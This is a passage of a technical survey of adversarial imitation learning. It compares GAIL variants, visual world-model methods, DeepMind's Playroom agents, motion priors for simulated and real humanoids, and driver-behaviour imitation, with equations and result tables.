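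Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, located the fault in the labels. GAIL treats everything the learner does as a negative example, including its successes. They proposed treating the learner's frames as unlabelled, a mixture in which a share $\eta$ are successes like the expert's and the rest are failures. Let $L$ be the average of $-\log(1-D)$ over a set of frames, which is the discriminator's loss if all of them are failures. Then

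$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{failures}}=L_{\text{learner}}-\eta\,L_{\text{expert}},$$

so the loss on failures can be estimated without knowing which frames they are.

If $\eta=0.5$ and the discriminator uses a shadow to tell expert frames from learner frames, giving every expert frame 0.99 and every learner frame 0.01, the right-hand side is $0.01-0.5\times4.61=-2.29$. A real loss can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a sign of overfitting. When the estimate falls too far below zero, the algorithm reverses that part of the update. If the discriminator also gives 0.99 to the successful half of the learner's frames, and 0.01 only to the other half, the right-hand side is 0.005 and training continues.

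Xu and Denil tested the idea on a simulated walking body and a simulated Jaco arm. The demonstrations came from trained policies, 50 for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Only the discriminator received camera images; the policy received compact observations, so the test isolated the effect of the reward. On lifting, GAIL without augmentation learned nothing. With augmentation and dropout it learned, but the new method learned faster and came close to the expert's performance. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The new method did far better, though it fell short of the best possible performance. It also kept an advantage when the irrelevant objects had different shapes in the demonstrations.

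Xu and Denil trained this discriminator without labeling which frames were free of the task, so the result counts against a strong reading of the claim that generic methods can't suffice. But their method only makes the discriminator accept a set share $\eta$ of the learner's frames, and which frames it accepts depends on what is easiest for the network. When $\eta$ was too low, the discriminator classified everything as a failure, and when it was too high, everything as a success. They chose $\eta$ by search and kept it fixed, although the learner's real share of successes rises during training. They didn't compare the method with TRAIL.

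A third approach is to look for features that are reliable under varied conditions. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, assume the data come from several settings, such as different experts or different stages of the learner's training. If the discriminator could lower its loss in one setting by being more or less confident, it is probably using a feature whose meaning varies between settings. They therefore penalize the squared slope of the loss with respect to the discriminator's confidence.

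On simulated bodies with compact observations, the penalty raised GAIL's score from 2,163 to 4,291 on Ant, where the expert scored 4,304, and from 942 to 2,353 on HalfCheetah, about a quarter of the expert's 9,019. In a simple navigation task, it improved the average score in 16 of the 32 combinations of settings that Ovinnikov and Buhmann list and worsened it in the other 16, although they describe the benefit as consistent. They added no spurious feature to any of these tests and left images to future work, so their results don't show whether the penalty would help a robot ignore a shadow.

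All these remedies add an assumption that the demonstrations don't contain. TRAIL assumes that early frames hold no information about the task, Xu and Denil assume that a certain share of attempts succeed, and Ovinnikov and Buhmann assume that the settings vary. Even augmentation assumes that brightness and small rotations don't matter, which would be wrong for a robot that has to switch on a lamp. Żołna and colleagues' logical point therefore still holds, but fairly weak assumptions can help a lot in practice.

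### Learning from video without the actions

A video of someone stacking blocks doesn't record the commands that moved the arm, which GAIL's discriminator needs as input. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, replaced the action with the next state. Their method, GAIfO, compares how often expert and learner make each transition from a state $s$ to a state $s'$,

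$$\rho_\pi(s,s')=\sum_a P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a),$$

where $P$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to $s'$. The derivation then follows the one from 2016, with the same regulariser and the same game, except that the discriminator scores $D(s,s')$.

Two policies can produce the same state transitions if different actions have the same effect. GAIfO can't distinguish between such policies, which Torabi and colleagues accept because they want to reproduce the effect. Single states would not provide enough information, however, because a hand turning a valve clockwise passes through the same positions as one turning it counterclockwise, but in a different order.

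On simulated pendulums and walking bodies with compact observations, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which was also given the expert's actions. Torabi and colleagues then gave the policy and the discriminator only raw images, stacked a few at a time to show motion. GAIfO fell short of the expert, which had trained on compact observations, but matched a policy trained on the true reward from the same images. This suggests that the shortfall came from having to learn from images rather than from lacking the reward or the actions.

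Chaudhury, Kimura and colleagues (2018) proved in *Injective State-Image Mapping facilitates Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning* that comparing images instead of states loses nothing in principle, provided that different states always produce different images. This condition fails if the arm moves behind an obstacle. In their simulations, the policy received compact observations and the discriminator received pairs of video frames. Their method scored 2,506 on Walker from one demonstration and 5,606 from 25, while GAIL, using the true states and actions, scored 5,674 and 5,597.

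This theorem applies to an ideal discriminator and guarantees only that the image contains the necessary information. In the TRAIL experiments, the camera showed every block clearly, but GAIL's discriminator used the images to memorise the positions of irrelevant blocks.

### Giving the discriminator a summary of the image

Another way to keep shadows out of the reward is to have a second network reduce each image to a short list of numbers. The discriminator then compares these numbers instead of the images.

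In *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer* (2022), Karnan, Torabi and colleagues trained a *state observer*, a network that predicts the robot's joint angles and speeds from three consecutive frames. The training data took no extra work to collect, because a robot can record its own joint readings while a camera films it. The observer estimates the expert's joint angles from video, and the discriminator compares these with estimates for the learner. Using estimates for both worked better than using the learner's true readings, probably because the discriminator could otherwise have identified the expert by the observer's errors. The discriminator receives only the estimates, so a shadow on the floor can affect it only by changing them.

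The researchers ran six simulated movement tasks for 2 million steps each. The method performed nearly as well as GAIfO with access to the expert's true states on two pendulum tasks and Hopper, but fell further short on HalfCheetah and Walker. The approach suits walking better than stacking, because joint angles don't show where the blocks are. For tasks like stacking, researchers would have to add the positions of the relevant objects to the joint angles.

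*Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces V-MAIL, which learns the summary of the images during training. Its *world model* has three parts: one compresses the images so far into a list of numbers $z$, another predicts the next $z$ from the current one and an action, and the third rebuilds the image from $z$. The discriminator compares the learner's values of $z$ and actions with those from the demonstrations. The learner can also practise on the world model's predictions, which produces new data for the discriminator without moving the robot.

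Practising in a model is only as good as the model. If its prediction of the next state is off by at most $\alpha$ in total variation distance, the imitation gap satisfies

$$\big|V^{\pi_E}-V^{\pi}\big|\le\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\hat\rho_\pi,\rho_E)+\frac{\alpha R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\hat\rho_\pi$ is the learner's occupancy measure inside the model and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. The model's error is multiplied by the square of the horizon, as a cloned policy's error is. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, an $\alpha$ of just 0.001 allows a gap of 10 points out of a possible 100, even if the learner looks exactly like the expert inside the model.

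V-MAIL did well on four of five simulated tasks, with 10 demonstrations for each. It nearly matched the expert on two locomotion tasks and drove a racing car almost as well as the expert after about 200,000 steps. It also learned to turn a valve with a three-fingered robot hand in under 100,000 steps, which is less than an hour and a half of practice at 20 steps a second. No method solved the fifth task, rotating two balls in a simulated human-like hand, though V-MAIL made some progress with 25 demonstrations. SQIL and the off-policy version of GAIL, both trained with augmented images, often improved at first and then got worse.

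Part of V-MAIL's benefit came from compressing the images. When the researchers used the world model only for compression and let the learner practise in the real environment, training was more stable than on raw pixels but needed about 30% more data than V-MAIL.

The world model also let V-MAIL learn new tasks without further practice. After training on standing and running, V-MAIL received 10 demonstrations of walking and learned to walk entirely inside the model, reaching 92.7% of the expert's score. Cloning the same demonstrations reached 26.8%. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the model's compact summary of the scene may not cope with many cluttered objects or with soft ones, both common in homes.

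Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, dropped the world model. They used a network that summarises the last few frames and trained it only through the value function. The policy and the discriminator take the summary as input, but training them doesn't change the network. The discriminator therefore can't adjust the summary to emphasise a spurious feature, although the summary may still contain one.

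They tested two versions on 13 simulated tasks: LAIL, which has the expert's actions, and LAIfO, which has only video. The experts supplied 100 episodes per task, and the learners trained for 1 million or 3 million frames. PatchAIL, which runs its discriminator on the image itself, also learned without the actions. Some of the average scores:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | V-MAIL | LAIL | PatchAIL | LAIfO |
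|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 881 | 329 | 512 | 873 | 842 | 873 |
| Walker run | 640 | 133 | 516 | 625 | 569 | 618 |
| Cheetah run | 900 | 106 | 539 | 811 | 695 | 773 |
| Hopper hop | 217 | 46 | 72 | 208 | 191 | 206 |
| Quadruped run | 950 | 340 | 127 | 697 | 471 | 516 |

LAIL had a higher average than V-MAIL on all 13 tasks. V-MAIL's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 367 on the cheetah task, so it is less reliable than the original paper suggests. LAIfO beat PatchAIL on only 9 of the 13 tasks, but on the walking and hopping tasks it reached 75% of the expert's score in roughly a quarter of PatchAIL's time or less. Leaving the expert's actions out of the demonstrations hardly mattered on most tasks. Giammarino and colleagues proved that the actions are unnecessary if the true reward depends only on how the state changes.

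LAIfO also needed little video. From a single episode of the running walker, it scored 612, while cloning scored 29. But the expert and the learner had the same body, surroundings and camera, which Giammarino and colleagues name as their main limitation. None of these would match in a video of a person stacking blocks in a kitchen. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2025) is a later attempt to make adversarial imitation tolerate visual differences. It uses an image representation inspired by event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of whole pictures.

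### Real robots and large-scale cloning

None of the camera-based results described so far comes from a physical robot. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) extends the combination of a world model and video without actions to the real world, but the main line of work on physical robots has taken a different approach.

*Vision-language-action models* are large networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and produce commands for a robot. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), developers generally train them by imitation and sometimes improve them afterwards with reinforcement learning. The imitation is supervised, as in behavioural cloning, and uses no discriminator.

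These models have the same weakness as cloning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, observe that most of them overfit to their demonstrations and become brittle when conditions change. They trained a world model on a large and varied collection of robot data, adapted it to a new robot with a few examples, and, as in V-MAIL, let the policy practise inside it. Unlike V-MAIL's, their reward measured whether the task was done rather than whether the behaviour looked like an expert's. Success rose by 5–17% on public benchmarks and by 24–30% on real robots.

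Other projects in the review also use task rewards for this second stage. One of them, VLA-RL, trained a reward model to give credit for partial progress. LUMOS is the closest to the adversarial methods. It trains a policy inside a world model and rewards it for staying near the expert's trajectories. It measures the deviation directly in the world model's compressed representation, so it has no discriminator to overfit.

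The evidence doesn't show that large-scale cloning outperforms adversarial imitation in a fair comparison. The cloned policies in the simulated tests were small networks trained on 200 demonstrations or fewer, and Giammarino and colleagues gave theirs only 10,000 training steps. Those tests don't show what a discriminator could add to a model trained on far more data, or whether it would still be needed.

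Cloning is more practical. A company with recordings from many robots can train on all of them together without moving a robot, and the variety of the recordings reduces drift. Where practice is still worthwhile, as in the second stage of training, a camera image can often show whether the block is on the tower. A reward based on that check doesn't depend on the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations.

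## An agent that sees, moves and talks in a simulated room

It is easy to write a program that checks whether a block is on a tower, but much harder to write one that checks whether a robot did whatever a person asked. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot to follow typed instructions and answer questions in a room full of toys. Their discriminator had to evaluate video and language together, and they knew of no earlier work that applied GAIL to such large observations.

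### The Playroom

The Playroom is an L-shaped 3D room whose size, furniture and toys change between episodes. One player, the *setter*, receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something" and makes up an instruction that fits the room. The other, the *solver*, carries it out. In one recording, the setter looked at a red toy plane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver found a blue keyboard near the same table and lifted that instead, which counted as a success. A hand-written reward would need a rule for every such ambiguity.

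Paid contractors played 610,608 of these games, each lasting up to two minutes, for a total of more than a year. The setters typed 320,144 different messages.

The policy received a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels and the text of the conversation. It acted 15 times a second. At each step it could turn its view, move, grab or drop an object, and say one word from a vocabulary of about 550.

Abramson and colleagues started with imitation and left rewards from human ratings for later, because an untrained policy almost never does what the setter asks. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a person rating the robot's attempts has to watch about a thousand before seeing anything to reward.

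### The training signals

Cloning trained a single policy to predict the human player's next action in both roles. The discriminator scored only what the solver saw and read, using nine images spread over about a second and the accompanying text. GAIL's discriminator normally scores actions as well. The discriminator's reward follows GAIL's original formula and teaches the policy to reach the situations that people reach, while cloning teaches it which action to take in a given situation. Only the solver trained on this reward, practising in 8,000 simulated rooms at once.

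The solver practised on instructions from a second copy of the policy, which played the setter. Early in training, that copy often asked for impossible things, so the best version of the system used human instructions for half the practice episodes. It rebuilt a room from the human recordings and replayed the human setter's words and movements.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and 15 actions a second, a reward one second away counted for about a fifth as much as an immediate one, and a reward three seconds away for less than 1%. Human solvers took 28 seconds on average to finish a task, so the discriminator could guide the solver's next few movements, but the solver had to learn most of the longer plan from cloning.

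Nine images hold about 187,000 numbers, which gives a discriminator many spurious features to rely on. Abramson and colleagues worried that it would memorise the exact shade of a patch of pixels in one recording and ignore what the players were doing, so they randomly cropped, rotated, shifted and sheared its images. Such augmentation can make a large difference. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (2022) reports that on a simulated task called finger-spin, GAIL with augmented images outscored cloning, but GAIL without augmentation scored zero.

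The other safeguard was an auxiliary task called *language matching*. The network receives an image and an instruction and has to tell whether they come from the same episode or the program has swapped in an instruction from another one. To do this well, it must learn, for example, what a red robot looks like. In the discriminator's training, this task had 100 times the weight of distinguishing people's behavior from the policy's, so it largely determined how the network represented images.

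The policy was also trained on language matching and on telling whether a named object, such as a yellow duck, was in view. The simulator, which tracks every object's position, supplied the correct answers for the second task.

### Starting from nothing

Abramson and colleagues compared the parts of their method on a simple task, for which they collected 40,498 successful human episodes. The instruction was always to put a named object on the bed. They used a program that checked which object ended up there to score the policies, not to train them.

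Without cloning, training on the discriminator's reward never raised the policy above its starting level, even with the auxiliary tasks. Cloning alone did slightly better, but the policy seemed to pick up objects at random and put them on the bed. Adding the discriminator's reward to cloning gave reasonable results. Adding the auxiliary tasks to cloning did as well or better, so the discriminator wasn't the only way to improve the cloned policy. Combining all three worked best.

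Abramson and colleagues concluded that GAIL is better at reshaping existing behaviour than at building it from scratch. This is plausible for a task like theirs, because an untrained policy moves at random, and none of its movements brings it noticeably closer to what a person would be doing a few seconds later. A cloned policy already picks up objects, so the reward can favour picking up the right one.

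But GAIL did build walking from nothing in the 2016 experiments, so the failure isn't a general property of the method. And "reshaping" suggests that cloning came first and the adversarial training afterwards, whereas the two signals were simply added together. The difference matters, as *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* found on simulated bodies with compact observations:

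| Training | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,776 | 789 | 2,967 |
| GAIL from scratch | 3,036 | 6,718 | 2,733 |
| Cloning first, then GAIL | 14 | 712 | 1,238 |
| Both together, with cloning fading out | 3,554 | 6,800 | 3,942 |

Cloning first and then switching to GAIL did no better than a random policy on Hopper and made no difference on the Reacher arm, though Orsini and colleagues had found a very small gain in most environments. Xu and colleagues argue that the untrained reward makes a cloned policy worse. If so, continuing to train on the cloning signal can counteract this effect. The Playroom results are therefore good evidence for training on both signals at once, but provide little evidence about adversarial training as a second stage.

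### Results on the full set of games

Abramson and colleagues tested the policies trained on the full dataset on six scripted tasks that a program could score, and then on free-form instructions from human setters. For the latter, people watched recordings of about 10,000 episodes per agent and judged whether the solver had succeeded. The table gives success rates in percent. From left to right, each column adds one ingredient, except the last, which gives the human rate.

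| Task | Cloning | + auxiliary tasks | + discriminator | + replayed setters | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 13 | 55 | 76 | 79 | 93 |
| Go to an object | 35 | 47 | 64 | 69 | 84 |
| Put one object near another | 14 | 19 | 32 | 37 | 65 |
| Name a colour | 18 | 43 | 47 | 57 | 73 |
| Say whether an object exists | 59 | 69 | 61 | 72 | 80 |
| Count objects | 27 | 34 | 32 | 28 | 85 |
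| Free-form instructions | 20 | 37 | 47 | 57 | over 90 |

When people gave instructions to the best agent live, it succeeded 59% of the time, so the judgements from recordings held up.

The discriminator helped with movement much more than with answering questions. It raised the score for lifting by 21 points and for going to an object by 17, but for colour naming by only 4, and scores on existence and counting questions fell. One likely reason is that the discriminator received only about a second of video, which is enough to recognise a hand closing on the right toy but not to determine whether there is a duck elsewhere in the room.

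No version learned to count. The best agent gave the right number 28% of the time, but so did a cloned policy that received no images, because small numbers are the most common answers.

Most of the improvement in connecting words to objects came from the auxiliary tasks. When the cloned policy played the setter and mentioned a coloured object, that object was in the room 24% of the time. Adding the auxiliary tasks raised this to 66%, and the full system reached 69%.

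One recorded episode suggests that the discriminator had learned something about the task. The instruction was to take the white robot and place it on the bed, and the reward rose when the solver found the robot and when it put the robot down. When Abramson and colleagues changed "white" to "red" in the text and ran the discriminator on the same images, it gave little reward, as it should. But this is a single example, and they don't report how often the discriminator passed such a test. They also noticed that the agent usually performed poorly when the discriminator began to reject unseen human recordings, the same sign of overfitting seen in Atari.

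The discriminator remained useful as the data grew. Abramson and colleagues trained agents on subsets from a sixteenth of the data to all of it. On the movement tasks, the agent with the discriminator improved faster with each doubling of the data than the agent without it.

The researchers trained each version twice. They used scores on the scripted tasks to choose the better run and when to stop it, which somewhat inflates those scores. The margins of error for the human judgements, about 1 point, reflect the number of episodes judged, not how much results might vary between training runs. A gap of 20 points between the full system and the version without a discriminator is unlikely to be luck, but a gap of 3 or 4 could be. On the bed task, the researchers didn't test GAIL alone, without cloning or the auxiliary tasks. They also didn't try giving the auxiliary tasks to only the policy or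 only the discriminator. Without these tests, it is unclear how much language matching helped the discriminator.

### Worse predictions, better behaviour

The agents trained with the discriminator were worse than the cloned agents at predicting what people did in held-out recordings, but better at the tasks.

A policy can be worse at predicting human actions and still do the task equally well. Suppose a stool stands in the way, and people walk around it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A policy that gives each side a probability of 50% scores an average log-probability of −0.69. One that goes left 95% of the time scores −1.52, which is much worse, although it gets around the stool just as reliably. Predicting human actions well means reproducing all of people's habits and hesitations, most of which don't affect whether the toy ends up on the bed.

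The test also follows the human's path through the room. The policy sees what the person saw at every step, so the test doesn't measure how the policy acts after its own mistakes, which is where practice should help.

The comparison may be slightly uneven. Cloning without a discriminator worked better at 30 actions a second than at 15, and if the reported versions used the faster rate, successive actions would have been easier to predict. But the basic finding doesn't depend on adversarial training, because the same team found it again in 2021 with agents that had no discriminator reward. Those agents behaved worse every time training was stopped at the lowest prediction error on held-out recordings.

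### The agent without a discriminator

The 2021 agent, MIA, comes from *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, by Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues. The researchers still used cloning, language matching and the games between setters and solvers, but dropped the discriminator's reward, the practice with a simulated setter, and the task of recognising objects in view. They also moved the simulation to a house with several rooms, collected 2.94 years of play, and had the policy choose eight movements in a row for each new image.

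They say they dropped the object task to stop using information that only a simulator has. They explain the other changes only by saying that they simplified the training. They don't mention GAIL, so they give no reason for abandoning it and don't report that it had failed.

MIA succeeded in over 70% of live interactions, or 75% of the human rate. That can't be compared directly with the 59% from 2020, because the house, the games and the data had all changed. In a fairer comparison, MIA was trained on the old Playroom data and beat the 2020 agent that used cloning and auxiliary tasks by 20% on average on the scripted tasks. That older agent averages 45% over the six tasks in the table, and the full adversarial system averages 57%. MIA would have scored about 53% if the 20% is relative, slightly below the adversarial system, or about 65% if it means percentage points, which is above it.

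Either way, a better-designed cloned policy achieved most or all of the discriminator's improvement without practising in the simulator. Adding a discriminator may have improved this policy further, but the team didn't publish that experiment.

A year later, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) returned to trial and error with a different reward. People watched recordings and marked the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake, about 5.1 million marks in all. A network learned a score $U$ that rises after good marks and falls after bad ones, and the reward for each step was the change in $U$. Training started from a cloned policy and kept the cloning signal throughout. The resulting policy succeeded in 89% of live interactions, which is 93% of the human success rate.

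This reward is also local. The researchers note that it is reliable only near the current policy, because people have judged only the behaviour they saw, so new marks are needed as the policy improves. But it measures progress on the task instead of resemblance to a person, so it doesn't reward the policy for copying human clumsiness. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that the cloned agent succeeded at building towers 28% of the time and people 61%. The agent reached 57% after one round of marks and training, and 72% after a second.

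## Humanoid motion, legged robots and driving

DeepMind's simulated robot had to use the same recordings to learn both what people wanted done and how people move. People who animate characters or program walking robots usually know the task already and can write a simple reward for it, such as progress toward a target. But a body trained on that reward alone often moves in ways that look unnatural or that a real machine couldn't manage. Adversarial imitation's main practical use has been to correct this. The discriminator scores how the body moves, and a hand-written reward defines the task.

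### A style reward and a task reward

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced *adversarial motion priors*, which score how natural a movement looks, whatever its purpose. The demonstrations were mostly motion capture, which records how an actor's body moves but not the commands that would make a simulated body move the same way. The discriminator therefore compares transitions from one moment to the next, as in Torabi and colleagues' GAIfO.

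For each of the two moments, the discriminator receives the velocity and rotation of the pelvis, the angle and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. Its output is a score $d$ instead of a probability, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[(d-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(d+1)^2\big]+\frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\lVert\nabla d\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_M$ is the average over the motion capture and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ the average over the character's own movements. The first two terms push the score toward 1 for recorded movements and $-1$ for simulated ones. The last term, the *gradient penalty*, stops the score from changing steeply around the recorded movements, where a slope could push the policy past them and cause oscillations. Peng and colleagues set $w$ to 10 and found the penalty more important than any other component they tested. Without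 it, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final movements had visible flaws.

The policy trains on a weighted sum of two rewards:

$$r=\tfrac12\,r_{\text{task}}+\tfrac12\,r_{\text{style}},\qquad r_{\text{style}}=\max\big[0,\;1-\tfrac14(d-1)^2\big].$$

With an ideal discriminator and no gradient penalty, the style reward is 0.75 for a transition that the character makes exactly as often as the actors do. It is 0.99 if the character makes the transition a tenth as often, and 0.17 if the character makes it ten times as often. The style reward is therefore local, like GAIL's, but it stays between 0 and 1, so it can't overwhelm the task reward.

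AMP still needs a reward that researchers write by hand for each task, for example one that rewards the character for moving in a given direction at a given speed. The discriminator replaces the reward terms usually added to make the motion look natural. *PALo* (2025), on four-legged robots, describes these terms as a collection of penalties for implausible joint movements and bonuses for symmetry and rhythm. They take expertise and repeated tuning, and a policy may still exploit loopholes in them.

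### What the characters learned

Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, dog and *Tyrannosaurus*. Their largest dataset had 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running, 434 seconds in all. Nobody labelled the clips or specified which one the character should use.

With this dataset, the humanoid walked at low target speeds, jogged at about 2.5 meters per second and ran at about 4.5. Its task score was 0.90 out of 1. With only walking clips, it never learned to run and scored 0.46, and with only running clips, it couldn't match the slow speeds and scored 0.63. The style reward affected its motion so strongly that, without suitable clips, it gave up task reward to keep its style.

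Given separate recordings of walking and punching, the humanoid also learned to walk up to a target and hit it, a combination no actor had performed. It did much worse on an obstacle course, where it scored 0.27 with clips of running, leaping and rolling.

The main alternative at the time was *motion tracking*, which rewards a character for matching one recording pose by pose. When the goal was to reproduce a single clip, tracking had a lower average error than AMP on 18 of 20 motions. Tracking's error was 1.8 centimeters on walking and 7.6 on a back-flip, while AMP's was 3.0 and 15.0. Peng and colleagues call the quality comparable, which seems fair for walking but generous for the back-flip. AMP's advantage is that it doesn't need a planner to choose which recording to follow at each moment.

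When trained on a front-flip, the AMP character learned to shuffle forward without falling instead of flipping. The style reward is never negative, and on most tasks a fall ended the episode, so the policy may have had the same incentive to prolong the episode that Kostrikov and colleagues identified in GAIL. AMP is also prone to *mode collapse*, where a policy trained on a large and varied dataset may imitate only a few of the behaviours.

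### Real robots

Natural movement has practical value because movements that exploit a simulator's physics don't transfer to a real robot. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot with a task reward and a style reward learned from a few seconds of motion capture of a German shepherd. The learned behaviour transferred to the physical robot, used little energy and changed gait naturally, without the long list of reward terms that engineers often add to rule out impossible movements.

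Other researchers have applied the method to humanoids and robot arms. *RuN* (2025) describes earlier work that used AMP and human recordings to teach real humanoids to walk. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) applies AMP to humanoids that have to be designed around their appearance. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) reports that a real robot arm completed a manipulation task with smooth, human-like motion, using settings based on training in simulation.

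*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (August 2026) describes motion priors as a central component of humanoid control based on reinforcement learning. It also notes that an AMP discriminator rewards any movement that resembles the recordings, even if it doesn't suit the task at that moment, and that this problem grows with the dataset. For example, a humanoid told to sprint can earn style reward for walking convincingly. The proposed method learns which recordings suit which situation from the policy's own more successful attempts, so nobody has to label the clips.

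### Replacing the discriminator with a fixed score

AMP has to retrain its discriminator for every new policy, which means keeping the motion capture data. Peng and colleagues thought a trained discriminator should in principle be reusable. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Peng co-wrote, tested this by freezing a trained discriminator and using it to train a new policy on the same task.

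Across 12 walking styles, such as "zombie" and "high knees", ordinary AMP produced the right style 96% of the time, compared with 21% for AMP with a frozen discriminator. The frozen discriminator's accuracy fell as the new policy trained, which indicates that the policy was exploiting its errors. This is unusually direct evidence that a discriminator's reward is local.

Diwan's master's thesis, *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2024), gives a plausible explanation. The discriminator's output is arbitrary for movements that neither the expert nor the policy it was trained against makes, and a new policy makes many such movements early in training.

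SMP, short for score-matching motion priors, replaces the discriminator with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from data. Mu and colleagues train it once on motion capture and then freeze it. To score a movement of ten frames, the program adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ and asks the model to predict that noise. The prediction $\hat\epsilon_i$ is accurate if the movement resembles the training data, so the reward is

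$$r_{\text{style}}=\exp\Big(-\frac{w}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\lVert\hat\epsilon_i-\epsilon_i\rVert^2\Big).$$

The sum covers three noise levels. Heavy noise hides detail but gives usable guidance even when the character is far from moving like a person, while light noise exposes small faults such as jitter. The new policy also needs realistic starting poses. The same model generates them, so the recordings are no longer needed.

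The following task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, don't measure how natural the movement looked:

| Task | No motion prior | AMP | AMP, frozen discriminator | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Reaching a location | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Dodging a ball | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Matching a speed | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

Dodging shows the largest difference. The SMP character learned to jump out of the way, although the recordings for that task contained only running. Some of the difference could be due to tuning, because AMP kept its equal weights from 2021 on every task. On six single clips, where there was no task reward to balance, both methods had an average error of 4.6 centimeters. Training a policy took 11.5 hours with SMP and 6.2 hours with AMP, though SMP's model covered 100 styles and AMP's discriminator only one. Mu and colleagues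 also ran SMP policies on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, which walked, recovered its balance and performed a spinning kick.

SMP comes close to a global reward because one frozen model can train many policies from scratch. But the model rewards only style, and each policy still needs a hand-written task reward.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title as the thesis, used a related idea. Their method, NEAR, learns an *energy function*, a number that is high for movements close to the recordings and falls off smoothly with distance. It learns versions with different amounts of blurring and switches to sharper ones as the policy improves. In five runs per task, its results were mixed:

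| Motion | Recordings | NEAR's pose error | AMP's pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 clips, 249 s | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 clips, 33 s | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Crane pose | 3 clips, 25 s | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Left punch | 19 clips, 5 s | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Mummy walk | 1 clip, 5 s | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin-kick | 1 clip, 1 s | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR's movements matched the expert's smoothness more closely than AMP's on four of the six motions, and NEAR did better when the character also had to reach a target. AMP was clearly better with a single clip. Diwan and colleagues think this is because a classifier needs less data than a model of the whole distribution, though SMP's results with single clips suggest that not all such models have this problem. NEAR also keeps some of the instability it was meant to remove, because each switch to a sharper version changes the reward. Late in training,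 these switches often lowered the policy's return.

Other replacements keep more of the original method. *RuN* uses *generative motion priors*, in which a frozen model supplies reference movements for the policy to follow, and reports more natural and stable motion than with adversarial priors. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) aims to prevent mode collapse by first distilling expert controllers into a compact space of skills, but it still uses a discriminator to organise that space. All its tests were in simulation. AMP also remains in use, as the main setting for the context-aware method of August 2026, which treats SMP as an extension.

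### Imitating drivers on a highway

Simulated traffic needs drivers who behave like people, including when they change lanes or make mistakes. Modeling these drivers is closer to pure imitation than animation is, because the goal is to reproduce what people do, while animation aims to complete a task in a particular style.

*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) applied GAIL to recordings of real traffic on two California highways, 45 minutes from each. The policy controlled one car's acceleration and turn rate, ten times a second. It received 51 numbers: eight on the car and its lane, 40 on the distance and relative speed of whatever lay in each of 20 directions, and three flags for a collision, driving off the road and driving in reverse. The other cars replayed their recorded paths but could brake to avoid hitting the policy's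 car from behind.

The researchers simulated 1,000 ten-second scenes 20 times each. Behavioral cloning predicted a car's path better for about the first two seconds, but then its errors accumulated. Of the learned policies, only those trained with GAIL stayed on the road for long stretches, and they also collided least. The best GAIL policy, which had a memory of earlier observations, came closest to the human rate of lane changes. It rarely braked hard, though, and on straight roads it kept making small alternating turns where a person would hold the wheel still.

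The collision rates are hard to interpret. A rule-based driver designed never to collide crashed about as often as the best GAIL policy, probably because the replayed cars couldn't react properly. Testing with replayed cars will overstate the collisions of any policy that departs from the recording.

*Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019) replaced 100 cars at once with copies of the learned policy and ran them for 20 seconds, so one car's mistake changed the observations of the cars around it. The method also adds further reward to the imitation signal, which Kuefler and colleagues had suggested as a way to penalise their policy's oscillations. *SHAIL* (2022), on city driving, restricts the policy to choosing among a fixed set of low-level controllers, so the policy learns from adversarial training which manoeuvre to make but not how to carry it out.

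### City driving at Waymo

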